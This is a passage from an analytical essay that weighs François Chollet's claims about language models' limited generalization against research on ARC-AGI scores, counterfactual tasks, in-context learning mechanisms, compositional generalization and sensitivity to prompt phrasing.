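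Chollet takes a score near 10% as a sign of no fluid intelligence, because he regards ARC-AGI-1 as essentially a binary test with little room between failure and success. But the reasoning systems in the same comparison scored anywhere from 16% to 76%, so the test does measure intermediate levels of ability. A rise from 0% to 10% is small, but it may still be some progress.

His record also stops in early 2025. It would count against him if newer models, answering without reasoning first, scored clearly higher than the older ones. A March 2026 copy of the leaderboard in Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize* lists runs of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning switched off. For some later models, ARC Prize has published only runs with reasoning. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), for instance, gives results at two high levels of reasoning effort and none without reasoning. The 10% figure therefore covers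 only models up to GPT-4.5 and may not hold for current ones.

Even a clear rise in scores might not isolate the effect of scale. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* uses the label "Base LLMs" for standard language models that answer in a single attempt without extended reasoning. A newer model can also answer this way with its reasoning switched off, but its developers have trained it to reason, and that training may have changed its direct answers too. That setting can also be misleading, because the model may still be able to carry notes from one turn to the next. GPT-6 Astra could do this when it scored 35.2% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning effort set to "none", according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

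Low scores may also have causes other than novelty. A language model usually receives a grid as text, one row after another. If each cell is one token, as OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports for its own models, a cell in a grid 30 cells wide is at least 30 tokens away from the one directly below it. The model then has to relate tokens at regular intervals to detect a vertical line that a person sees at a glance. OpenAI warns more generally that evaluation results also reflect choices about settings and prompts.

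Models can solve the tasks in text form. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that reasoning models working from text have since reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The text format may still hurt models more when they have to answer at once, because they cannot first write down where the shapes are. Models without reasoning probably score low partly because they have trouble reading the grid and partly because they have trouble finding the rule.

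Chollet expects his readers to score above 95% and attributes the gap between them and the models to their ability to adapt, but the gap also reflects different experience. Even if Core Knowledge is innate, adults have spent decades watching objects move, overlap and disappear behind one another, and many have played board games and solved visual puzzles. A model trained mostly on text has had little equivalent practice. This objection is weaker for the comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-4.5, since neither had a person's experience. Lack of such practice could still help explain why scores rose slowly between them, if the larger model learned little about space from its additional training data.

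In any test of novelty, researchers can search a dataset for copies of a question, but they cannot show that a web-sized collection contains nothing with the same solution in another form. Developers may also deliberately train on similar tasks. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that AI companies now tune their systems to ARC's logic, and that drops in performance suggest models still memorise public data.

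High scores are hard to interpret when a model may have trained on similar tasks without researchers knowing, but such training cannot explain low scores, because it should only help. In this respect, the scores of about 10% or less are solid evidence that the models of that period had trouble with the tasks. To show that novelty caused the trouble, researchers need to compare each unfamiliar task with a familiar one of similar difficulty.

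### Familiar tasks with changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared language models' performance on tasks they did well with their performance on versions of those tasks that changed an underlying assumption. For example, they moved arithmetic from base 10 to base 9, and they swapped the starting positions of knights and bishops in chess before asking the model whether an opening was legal.

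*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes a task as a function f that takes an input x and depends on a set of assumptions w, called the world model. The default version of the task uses the usual w, and the counterfactual version uses a different one. If a model has learned f as a general procedure, it should be able to apply it with the new w. If it has only learned how f behaves under the usual assumptions, its accuracy should fall.

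Adding 45 and 37 shows how base 9 differs from base 10. In base 10, 5 + 7 is 12, so we write 2 and carry 1, and the answer is 82. In base 9, the columns stand for nines and ones. The sum of 5 and 7 is one nine and three ones, so we write 3 and carry 1. The next column gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 83. Both additions take the same number of steps, and the only change is that we carry at nine instead of ten.

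A model could fail simply because it did not understand the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, a simpler question about the changed conditions. For base 9, the question might be which number follows 18. The answer is 20, because 8 is the highest digit.

The experiment tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. The models did consistently and substantially worse on the counterfactual versions, whether or not the prompt asked them to work step by step. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks, so misunderstanding the rule does not explain most of its drop in performance. In most cases, though, the models still did better than chance on the counterfactual versions.

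This is better evidence for Chollet than a low ARC-AGI score, because the familiar version of each task acts as a control. It supports his view that familiarity matters a great deal, but not the word "helpless", since a model with nothing to apply to base 9 should have done no better than chance. The models seem to have learned procedures that partly transferred to the new conditions.

The control is also imperfect. Most people would be slower and less accurate in base 9 too, even if they understood it, because they have practised base 10 since childhood. A gap between the two versions therefore doesn't by itself show whether a system is reciting or understands but lacks practice. Base 9 does appear on the web, and someone who knows how column addition works only needs to change the carrying rule. By the definition above, the task is rare and only mildly novel, which makes the models' losses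 more striking but leaves open how they would do on a more novel task.

These models date from 2023, and the size of their gap doesn't tell us how large it is in current models. Today's reasoning models solve nearly all the tasks in ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-4-generation models did badly, and they can reason at much greater length about an unfamiliar rule before answering. A repeat would have to measure both versions again and compare direct answers with answers after reasoning.

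### Altered puzzles

Chollet's question about ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers uses the same method on a smaller scale. He says language models also struggle with altered versions of the Monty Hall problem and tend to give the standard answer whether or not it makes sense.

In the original problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three, because it wins whenever the first choice was wrong.

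If the doors are made of glass and the contestant has already picked the car, anyone who reads the question properly will advise against switching, so a model that recommends it is very probably repeating the standard answer. The evidence is less clear if the puzzle is changed so that the host does not know where the car is and reveals a goat by luck. In six typical games, the first choice is right in two and wrong in four, but in two of those four the host accidentally reveals the car. Of the four games left, switching wins two and loses two, so it wins half the time. Many people would get this wrong too, so a model's error could come from the difficulty of the problem. The best altered puzzles are therefore easier than the originals, as the steel question is.

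Developers have patched the prompts Chollet mentions, so a test has to use new versions. He says patched prompts still fail after small changes, but he names no model and gives no failure rate. With 100 materials and weights from 1 to 100 kilos, the steel question has 99 million versions that compare two different materials, too many to patch one by one. A few hundred of them, drawn at random, would be enough to estimate how often a model still goes wrong.

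A high score on that test would show that patching had taught the model something more general than the individual answers. But it would not refute Chollet, because developers can anticipate variations such as new weights and materials, and he accepts that deep learning can achieve local generalization. A high failure rate would show weaker generalization than he attributes to deep learning, since the models would be failing on problems close to their training examples.

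## Learning from examples in the prompt: stored functions or new ones

A model with frozen weights can often do a task after seeing a few solved examples in its prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it looks like the adaptation that Chollet says such models lack. In Deep Learning with Python, he attributes in-context learning to retrieving memorised functions and says that a model cannot produce a new program on its own while in use.

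### Fixed parameters and fixed behaviour

Frozen parameters do fix the function that a model computes, but that function takes the whole prompt as input, including the examples. The frozen model y = 3x could not use the correction that 10 should give 14, because x was its only input. A fixed function can also take an example pair (x₁, y₁) along with the query x:

output = (y₁ / x₁) × x

This function has nothing left to adjust. If the user enters the correction as the example (10, 14), it returns 14 for a query of 10 and 7 for a query of 5. Given the example (2, 6), it returns 30 for a query of 10. It fits a line y = wx to whatever example it receives, even if nobody stored that line in it.

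A Transformer could carry out a procedure like this if training had produced one. It could also store functions such as y = 2x and y = 3x and use the example to choose between them. Both designs keep their parameters frozen, and both answer correctly after the example (2, 6). Their answers differ only when the example comes from a function that isn't stored, such as y = 3.7x. Frozen parameters therefore don't show which design a model uses. The evidence has to come from inside the model or from tasks that were certainly absent from its training.

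### A task in a single vector

The best evidence that models retrieve stored functions comes from experiments that move a task from one prompt to another. A typical prompt is "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →", which the model should continue with "light". Each layer of a Transformer updates a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state. Attention heads within the layer carry information from one token's position to another.

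Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task. They ran the model on many correct prompts for a task and recorded each head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that "hot" might be paired with "night", which made the right answer less likely. On the shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

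In GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, the researchers kept the 10 attention heads out of 448 that helped most across all tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task. The researchers tested the vector by adding it to the hidden state of the last token in a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers, and letting the remaining layers run as usual.

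| Model | New prompt | Accuracy without the vector | Accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Query only | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | Query only | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | Shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The scores are averages over six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French. They cover only queries the model already got right with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the model's ability the vector preserves.

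The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed sentences such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", it gave an antonym less than 3% of the time without the antonym vector and between 46% and 68% of the time with it. The vector is more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues replaced it with a substitute that matched its 100 most probable output words, accuracy without examples fell from 48.2% to 4.8%.

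Hendel, Geva and Globerson found much the same with a simpler method in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They gave a model examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and copied the last arrow's hidden state from a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the arrow's hidden state with the copy. Across 18 tasks and several models, this kept around 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples in the prompt. Without examples or a copied vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

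They also inserted vectors that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. In one test, the prompt showed verbs changing from present to past tense, but the inserted vector came from prompts that showed verbs changing to their "-ing" form. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

### What the vectors leave open

These results fit Chollet's account in one respect. A set of English–French word pairs doesn't contain the French for a word outside the set, so the model must have learned that translation in training. The examples can only indicate that translation is wanted. The same is true of tasks that ask for capital cities or antonyms. But this also means that these tasks can't show whether the model could learn something new from the prompt.

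The portable vector is compatible with either account. The function (y₁ / x₁) × x also has a portable value, the ratio y₁ / x₁. Someone could copy the value 3 from a run with the example (2, 6), insert it into a run with a different example, and get 30 for a query of 10. The 3 is learned from the example, yet it behaves just like a function vector. Hendel and colleagues describe their vector this way, as the parameter of a function. The early layers work out this parameter from the examples, and the later layers use it to apply the function.

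A model also takes more from its examples than a single vector. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-7B on tasks that run in two directions, such as turning lower-case letters into capitals and capitals into lower case. With ten examples in the prompt, the model got every answer right. With a single vector in place of the examples, it scored 91% and 99% on the separate directions but only 55% on a mixture of the two. On the mixture, it usually produced the right letter, but its choice of upper or lower case was close to chance.

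Dong and colleagues suggest that an inserted vector acts like a single example made by blending the real ones. In the simplified Transformers they analyse, one example yields a rule whose outputs all lie along one line in the model's internal space. A two-way task needs a rule that takes x to y and y back to x. Both x and y must then lie on that line, so y is some multiple c of x. Applying the rule twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. The rule can therefore do only two kinds of two-way task, copying (y = x) and negation (y = −x).

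Llama-7B's results match this prediction. The single vector scored 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, but did badly on the other two-way tasks. The proof doesn't cover full-scale language models, so the match is only suggestive. Whatever the explanation, the model gets more from ten examples than one vector holds. This doesn't show that it builds new functions, because swapping upper and lower case is a standard Python operation that the model may well have stored.

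Language models also contain induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by copying from the prompt. If a story introduces a character with an invented name, such as Dask Orvel, and later mentions "Dask" again, an induction head makes "Orvel" more likely to come next. Copying is a very simple procedure, but it works in a frozen model even for a name that never occurred in training, because the information comes entirely from the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats induction heads and the heads behind function vectors as distinct but correlated mechanisms. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related kind, symbolic induction heads, which contribute to learning abstract relations from examples and whose outputs can be thought of as function vectors.

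### Transformers trained to do regression

Nobody can list every function in a web-sized dataset, so some researchers train small Transformers on artificial data, where they know exactly which tasks the training data contains. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg et al., 2022) describes Transformers trained on prompts made of numerical examples, with the examples in each prompt generated by a single linear function. With its parameters frozen, the trained model predicted the values of unseen linear functions about as well as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line. Transformers trained on more complex families of functions, including decision trees and small neural networks, matched or beat learning algorithms designed for those families.

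One proposal is that a Transformer learns from examples in the prompt by carrying out gradient descent on them in its layers. Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the rule is y = wx, and w starts at 0. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss and a step size of 0.1, the first step raises w by 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5. The next two steps bring it to 2.25 and 2.625, halving the distance to 3 each time. Here w is a temporary quantity inside the model, like the hidden states, and the model's own parameters don't change.

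Attention is well suited to the first of these steps. After that step, the prediction for a query x is 0.1 × (3 × (1 × x) + 6 × (2 × x)). This adds up the answers in the prompt, each weighted by the product of its input and the query. Attention similarly adds up information from other tokens, weighted by how well they match the current one. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald and colleagues, 2022) gives explicit parameter settings with which a Transformer performs gradient descent on linear regression. This shows that frozen parameters can hold a learning algorithm, but not whether ordinary training arrives at the same settings. Raventós, Paul and colleagues say in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) that this question needs more experiments.

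### How many tasks it takes

Garg and colleagues' model practised on an endless supply of linear functions, so any new one may have resembled some it had already met. Raventós and colleagues therefore limited the supply. Each of their tasks was a list of eight hidden numbers, w₁ to w₈. An input was another eight numbers, x₁ to x₈, and the answer was w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ plus a little random noise. They fixed a set of M tasks in advance and trained a Transformer on about 128 million prompts, each with up to 16 examples of one task from the set. The inputs and noise were new every time. They then tested the frozen model on tasks from the set and on new ones.

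In their setting, we can calculate what an ideal database would do. It would give each of the M stored tasks a weight that falls steeply as the task's errors on the examples grow, then predict with the weighted average. An ideal learner would instead use ridge regression, a version of least squares that allows for noise and treats every possible task as a candidate.

Suppose each task multiplies its input by a hidden number w. The database holds w = 1 and w = 3, the new task is w = 5, and the prompt gives the example (2, 10). The stored tasks predict 2 and 6 for that input, so w = 3 fits much better and gets nearly all the weight. For a query of 4, where the correct answer is 20, the database then predicts 12. At the noise level Raventós and colleagues used, ridge regression estimates w at about 4.7 from the same example and predicts 18.8. More examples would bring ridge regression's prediction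 closer to 20, but the database's would stay at 12.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the Transformer behaved like the database, doing as well as possible on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions shifted from the database's towards those of ridge regression, until it handled new tasks about as well as the ideal learner.

The threshold lay between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks. Raventós and colleagues located it by training for longer on the same limited set of tasks, which made the model more like the database below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, the model therefore got better at tasks outside the set.

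This result counts against the idea that curve fitting itself turns a model into a database. In this experiment, a database would fit the training data best, even with 32,768 tasks, because the training prompts contain no other tasks. Above the threshold, gradient descent instead produced a general procedure that fitted the training tasks less well. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in training implicitly favours such solutions, but they do not identify it.

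A simpler explanation is that the Transformer ran out of room and stored the tasks in blurred form. Researchers tested this by blurring the database's stored tasks by the amount that gave the best results on new tasks, but the Transformer still did better than the database.

The threshold also grew much more slowly than the range of possible tasks. It was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ for tasks with 8, 16 and 32 hidden numbers. A grid with only two values for each of 32 hidden numbers would contain more than four billion tasks, so a threshold of about 65,536 tasks covers the space very thinly. Chollet's requirement that training data cover the surface densely does not hold for tasks in this setting.

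Below the threshold, more data of the same kind made the model worse at new tasks, so it needed variety as well as quantity. Making a small Transformer deeper or wider raised the number of tasks it required, but widening the standard model did not.

### What regression can and cannot settle

These experiments refute one version of Chollet's premise. Besides choosing among or averaging the functions it was trained on, a frozen model can apply a learning procedure to examples from a function it was not trained on.

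Chollet could reply that the model memorised a single program, linear regression, and retrieves it every time. This reply has some force, because the new tasks were all linear, and their hidden numbers and inputs came from the same distributions as in training. The tasks were therefore unseen but not very novel, and success on them is local generalization, applied to tasks instead of single inputs. A harder test would use a kind of function that the model had not been trained to learn.

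However, the reply changes what "fetching a memorised function" means. A stored learning procedure can produce a different function for each set of examples, so storing it is very different from storing the functions' answers. People also reuse learning methods they acquired earlier. The disagreement is then about how wide a range of tasks a model's learning procedures cover, which we cannot determine from its frozen parameters alone.

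The threshold is also hard to apply to language. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to divide a text corpus into tasks or measure how diverse they are, so no one can say which side of a threshold a given language model is on. Their models were also trained only on solved examples, which ordinary text rarely contains in that form. They think their results suggest that language models may be able to solve many tasks quite unlike their training text, but they have not tested this.

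### Recombining known parts

Chollet's stronger claim is that models cannot recombine what they know while in use. Tests of compositional generalization check this by giving a model new combinations of parts that it has learned separately or in other combinations. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced an influential test called SCAN, in which a model must translate commands into sequences of actions. SCAN has 20,910 commands built from 13 words. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three steps.

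They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a command one word at a time. When they put a random 80% of the commands in the training set, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. One of the best networks still got about 93% right after training on 4% of the commands, but only 5% right after training on 1%. These networks could clearly recombine known parts, at least when each part had appeared in many similar combinations.

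The networks did much worse when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. After training on commands that needed up to 22 actions, the best network got only 20.8% of the longer ones right. Some of the errors came from stopping at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni supplied the correct number of actions, accuracy rose to 60.2%, but many errors remained in the actions themselves.

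In another test, the network learned a basic command only by itself, then had to use it in combinations it had seen with other commands. Someone who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice". The best network scored 90.3% with "turn left". The networks did much worse with "jump", and Lake and Baroni describe them as failing spectacularly where they needed this kind of systematic composition. One likely reason is that a left turn also appeared in the answers to other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas a jump appeared only in the answer to "jump". The networks seem to have needed practice in using an action within longer sequences.

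SCAN's first results came from small recurrent networks that had learned nothing except these commands, so they say little about the abilities of today's language models. Todd and colleagues' function vectors provide a more direct look inside a Transformer. They took vectors for three tasks on lists of words: copying the first item, copying the last item and naming the capital of the first country. They then calculated

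last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

and inserted the result into GPT-J. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the model should answer "Paris". It was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it saw ten examples of the combined task. The same arithmetic worked badly for other tasks. For translating the last word into French, the combined vector scored 6%, compared with 45% for ten examples.

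The 60% result shows that a frozen model can carry out a combination of functions specified separately. But the researchers chose the combination, and selecting the right parts is half of what Chollet means by recombination. In Dong and colleagues' two-way tasks, the model has to make that choice. Llama-7B turned present-tense verbs into the past with 98% accuracy and past-tense verbs into the present with 99%, but its accuracy fell to 52% when the examples mixed the two directions. It made no errors when letter tasks were mixed in the same way. This model could therefore combine known functions, but not equally well across two simple tasks.

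### The cost of learning a combination

*Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) examines how much data a Transformer needs to learn a combined task when it also learns the parts. One task is a chain of clues. The solver starts with "ab", finds the word that begins with those letters, say "ab4fq", and writes down the word to its right. The last two letters of "ab4fq" then lead to the next word in the chain. The parts include copying a list forwards or backwards and following the chain without writing down the neighbours. Some of the neighbouring words also link to one another in the same way, so a solver can end up following the wrong chain.

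Thomm and colleagues trained LLaMA-style Transformers with about 150 million parameters on the parts and the full task together. The models mastered every part but needed about a million examples to master the combination, roughly ten times as many as all the parts together required. Leaving the parts out of training made little difference, which suggests the models mostly learned the full task from scratch. The pattern was similar on three other tasks. The researchers note that the number of tokens in the million examples is about six times the number of words a typical 13-year-old has heard.

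For comparison, a simple search program that was given the parts as ready-made operations learned the combination from one example. This shows how little information the combination adds, but the program had an easier job because it did not have to work out what the operations were. The Transformers also showed some sign of having shared parts inside them. A model that had already learned the full task learned one of the task's parts faster than a new model did, although it still needed 25,000 to 50,000 examples.

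Their paper also proves that, for some families of problems, a network that memorises its training data needs far more data than an ideal learner. The proof embeds a hard mathematical problem in the training data and relies on the widely held assumption that no fast method can solve it. It applies to networks that memorise quickly and then stop improving on new cases. The regression models above the task threshold did not behave that way, so the proof does not establish a general limit on gradient descent.

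These training results support Chollet's complaint that deep learning is inefficient, but the models did eventually learn the combinations almost perfectly. The results also concern learning during training, while "zero ability to recombine" is a claim about models in use. Thomm and colleagues tested that claim by prompting GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro with the chain task. Given eight solved examples, neither model solved any cases, and adding a description of the task or worked steps did not help. On a second task, which required reversing the chain and counting matches, GPT-4 reached 42% when the examples spelled out a hand-made procedure, but in writing that procedure the researchers had done the recombining themselves.

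OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview could not infer the chain task from examples alone either. It reached 70% when it was given a description of the procedure and allowed to write out its steps. GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro, which also failed, are from an older generation of models. Today's reasoning models do very well on ARC-AGI-2, but they write at length before they answer, so their scores do not show how well a current model can recombine what it knows when it has to answer immediately.

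## Sensitivity to phrasing

Phrasing sensitivity is a change in a model's answers when the wording or format of a question changes but its meaning does not. A model that infers its task from the prompt should infer the same task however the user words it. Chollet says that language models often fail to do this, and that users have to search for wordings that work.

### Four kinds of change

Researchers often discuss four different changes together. The table applies each to the question "Mia has 12 stamps and buys 5 more. How many stamps does she have?"

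| Change | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Format | "QUESTION >> Mia has 12 stamps and buys 5 more…" | 17 |
| Paraphrase | "Mia buys 5 stamps to add to her 12. What is her total?" | 17 |
| Names or numbers | "Omar has 12 stamps…" or "Mia has 48 stamps…" | 17 or 53 |
| Irrelevant fact | "…Two of the stamps are blue…" | 17 |

If f(x) is the model's answer to a question x, and T is a change that preserves the meaning, the model should satisfy

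f(x) = f(T(x))

A model is invariant to phrasing if its answer stays the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't test invariance, because it changes the right answer. At most, the model can be expected to solve both versions, and only if the new arithmetic is no harder. Adding a fact preserves the meaning only if the fact is irrelevant, and readers can disagree about whether it is. Invariance is also worth little without accuracy, since a model that answers 17 to every question is perfectly invariant.

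### The prompt as an address

Chollet compares the model to a database in which two wordings of the same request are slightly different addresses, so the first wording a user tries may not be the best. Deep Learning with Python therefore describes prompt engineering, or wording prompts to get better results, as a trial-and-error search through nearby addresses, like trying different keywords in a search engine. Chollet argues that a system that understood the request wouldn't need this search, because replacing "rewrite" with "rephrase" adds no information about the task.

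This account explains small differences between answers better than large ones. If the stored programs blend smoothly into one another, a slightly different address should give a slightly different answer. But a smooth curve can be very steep. The function y = 1/(1 + e^(−100x)) rises from 0.7% to 99.3% as x goes from −0.05 to 0.05. The address account therefore allows a small change in phrasing to have almost no effect or to completely reverse the answer, and does not predict how sensitive a given model will be.

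It also doesn't explain why two wordings of the same request should have different addresses. A network could learn to map both to the same internal point in its early layers. Todd and colleagues extracted an antonym vector from lists of word pairs and found that it also worked in ordinary sentences, which suggests that models do some of this.

One of Chollet's examples does not fit his argument. He says that adding "Please think step by step" can greatly improve an answer without adding information about the task. But that instruction makes the model write out intermediate steps and use them as input, so it does more computation before answering. A pupil told to show their working may also do better, even if they understood the original question.

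### What next-word prediction rewards

A more specific reason to expect phrasing sensitivity is that the training loss rewards a language model only for predicting the next token. It does not compare the model's answers to two versions of a question, so training encourages the model to answer both the same way only as far as the data contain both versions with the same answer.

Suppose a question appears in the training data 999 times in a common wording and once in a rare one, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in the common wording and 0.5 in the rare one. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.105 for the common wording and 0.693 for the rare one. Raising the probability for the rare wording to 0.9 would lower the average loss by only about half a percent. If a wording never appears, training does not directly reward handling it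 correctly, and whether the model does so depends on how it generalizes.

Invariance to phrasing would sometimes make prediction worse. A question typed carelessly on a forum may be more likely to get a careless reply than the same question in a textbook, so a good predictor of internet text should continue the two differently.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predicted from this training task that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the input or the correct output was a likely piece of text. They tested both models on eleven tasks, many of which have one right answer that probability should not affect.

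| GPT-4's task | Accuracy, likely or common version | Accuracy, unlikely or rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher (likely or unlikely output) | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words (likely or unlikely output) | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a sentence in a cipher (likely or unlikely input) | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin (common or rare variant) | 42% | 23% |

Probability can matter in such tasks if the model's working leaves the answer uncertain. Suppose its decoding of a message favours an unlikely sentence over a likely one by 4 to 1, but the likely sentence is ten times as common in ordinary text. Combining the two gives odds of 10 to 4 for the likely sentence, which is the wrong answer. A system that decoded every letter with certainty would not need the frequencies.

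McCoy and colleagues mostly vary the content of a task or the task itself, so their tests do not measure sensitivity to phrasing in the strict sense. Their explanation also applies to phrasing, though, because unusual wording is an unlikely input. They found that the input's probability mattered less than the output's, which suggests that unusual wording should hurt performance less than an unlikely answer does.

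In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), the same group tested OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. o1 did substantially better than earlier models on many of the tests but showed the same qualitative pattern, so reasoning training reduced the errors without removing the advantage of likely text. o1 is now two years old, and someone would have to repeat the comparison on current models to learn how much of that advantage remains.

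### Formats, scoring and chance

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) published the best-known measurements of format sensitivity in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They took 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks and wrote rules for generating equivalent prompt formats. The rules changed details such as the capitals in a label like "Passage", the punctuation after it and the spacing between parts of the prompt, but kept the instructions and solved examples the same. For each task, they drew ten formats at random and calculated the spread, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

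The median spread in accuracy between formats was 7.5 percentage points across LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, and on one task LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 points. In a search of 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The effect persisted with larger models, more solved examples and training on instructions. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, which fits the address account, since each model would have its own map.

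Scores would vary between prompts even if format made no difference. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly on average, its score on a random sample of 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of five independent scores averages about 2.3 standard errors, so five equally good prompts, each tested on its own 100 questions, would show a gap of about 9 points by chance.

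Using the same questions in every format reduces this noise, because an easy set of questions then raises every score. Only questions whose result changes between formats contribute to the difference in accuracy. If, out of 100 questions, a new format turns four right answers wrong and four wrong answers right, the standard error of the difference is √8/100, or 2.8 points, compared with 5.7 points for two separate sets of questions.

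Sclar and colleagues compared prompt formats using shared datasets of 1,000 questions. With that many questions, the highest and lowest of ten independent scores near 80% would differ by about 4 points by chance, and sharing questions across formats should reduce that spread. Their median spread of 7.5 points is probably not just noise, but the comparison is rough because their search method tests some formats on fewer questions than others.

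Scoring is a more serious problem. Sclar and colleagues mainly checked which of the permitted answers the model gave the highest probability, and sometimes whether its output began with exactly the expected text. Both methods can misjudge a model that would correctly answer "The correct option is B". Comparing the probabilities of the bare letters can pick the wrong option, and requiring the output to start with "B" marks the correct answer wrong. A format that changes only how the model begins its reply can therefore change its score.

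Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much the scoring method affects measured sensitivity to phrasing. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions, the answer format and the way the prompt asked for a response. They scored the replies first with conventional methods and then with another language model, which compared the meaning of each reply with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with conventional scoring and 0.5 with the language model's scoring. The ranking of the four open models also became far more stable.

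The improvement did not depend on using a language model as judge. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, the conventional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, and scores varied about as little with it as with the judge. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artifact of evaluation. They did not rescore the models that Sclar and colleagues had tested, so it is unknown how much of the 76-point spread would remain.

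However, a model's average score can stay stable across templates even when its answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues also had people judge the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of questions, and for the other 27% at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the share was 48%.

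The researchers present the 73% as a sign of robustness, and it is compatible with a low error rate. If each answer independently had about a 2.6% chance of differing from the model's usual result on that question, 27% of questions would show at least one difference in 12 tries. But invariance must hold for each question. If a change makes four correct answers wrong and four wrong answers correct, the average stays the same, but f(x) = f(T(x)) is violated eight times.

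The newest models in that experiment date from early 2025, and the evidence on how wording affects current models is mostly anecdotal. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz described prompting as easy now in his newsletter, thezvi, and reproduced a badly misspelled request for Claude Opus 5.5 to work every day on unsolved puzzles. Despite the misspellings, the model solved two cipher challenges that had no recorded solver. A single case cannot show how often different wording would have changed the result.

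### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested how models handle familiar problems with new details. They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. Filling in every template 50 times gave 5,000 new problems that need the same steps as the originals. They prompted 25 models with eight solved examples and had them write out their working. In another version, called GSM-NoOp, they added a statement that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer.

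| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers in the problems, scores varied more and fell further below those on the original problems than when they changed only the names. They suggest that the models match questions to similar ones from training, and that some of the original problems may have leaked into the training data.

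Mirzadeh and colleagues also point to variation among the 50 versions of the test. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, although every version requires the same reasoning steps. But at the model's accuracy of about 79%, scores on 50 independent samples of 100 questions would typically span about 18 points. Names and numbers did affect which problems the model got right, since otherwise its scores would have been identical. But a student who understands the method and makes careless slips would produce a similar spread. The researchers say they would not expect such variation from a pupil with real mathematical understanding, but this is a conjecture.

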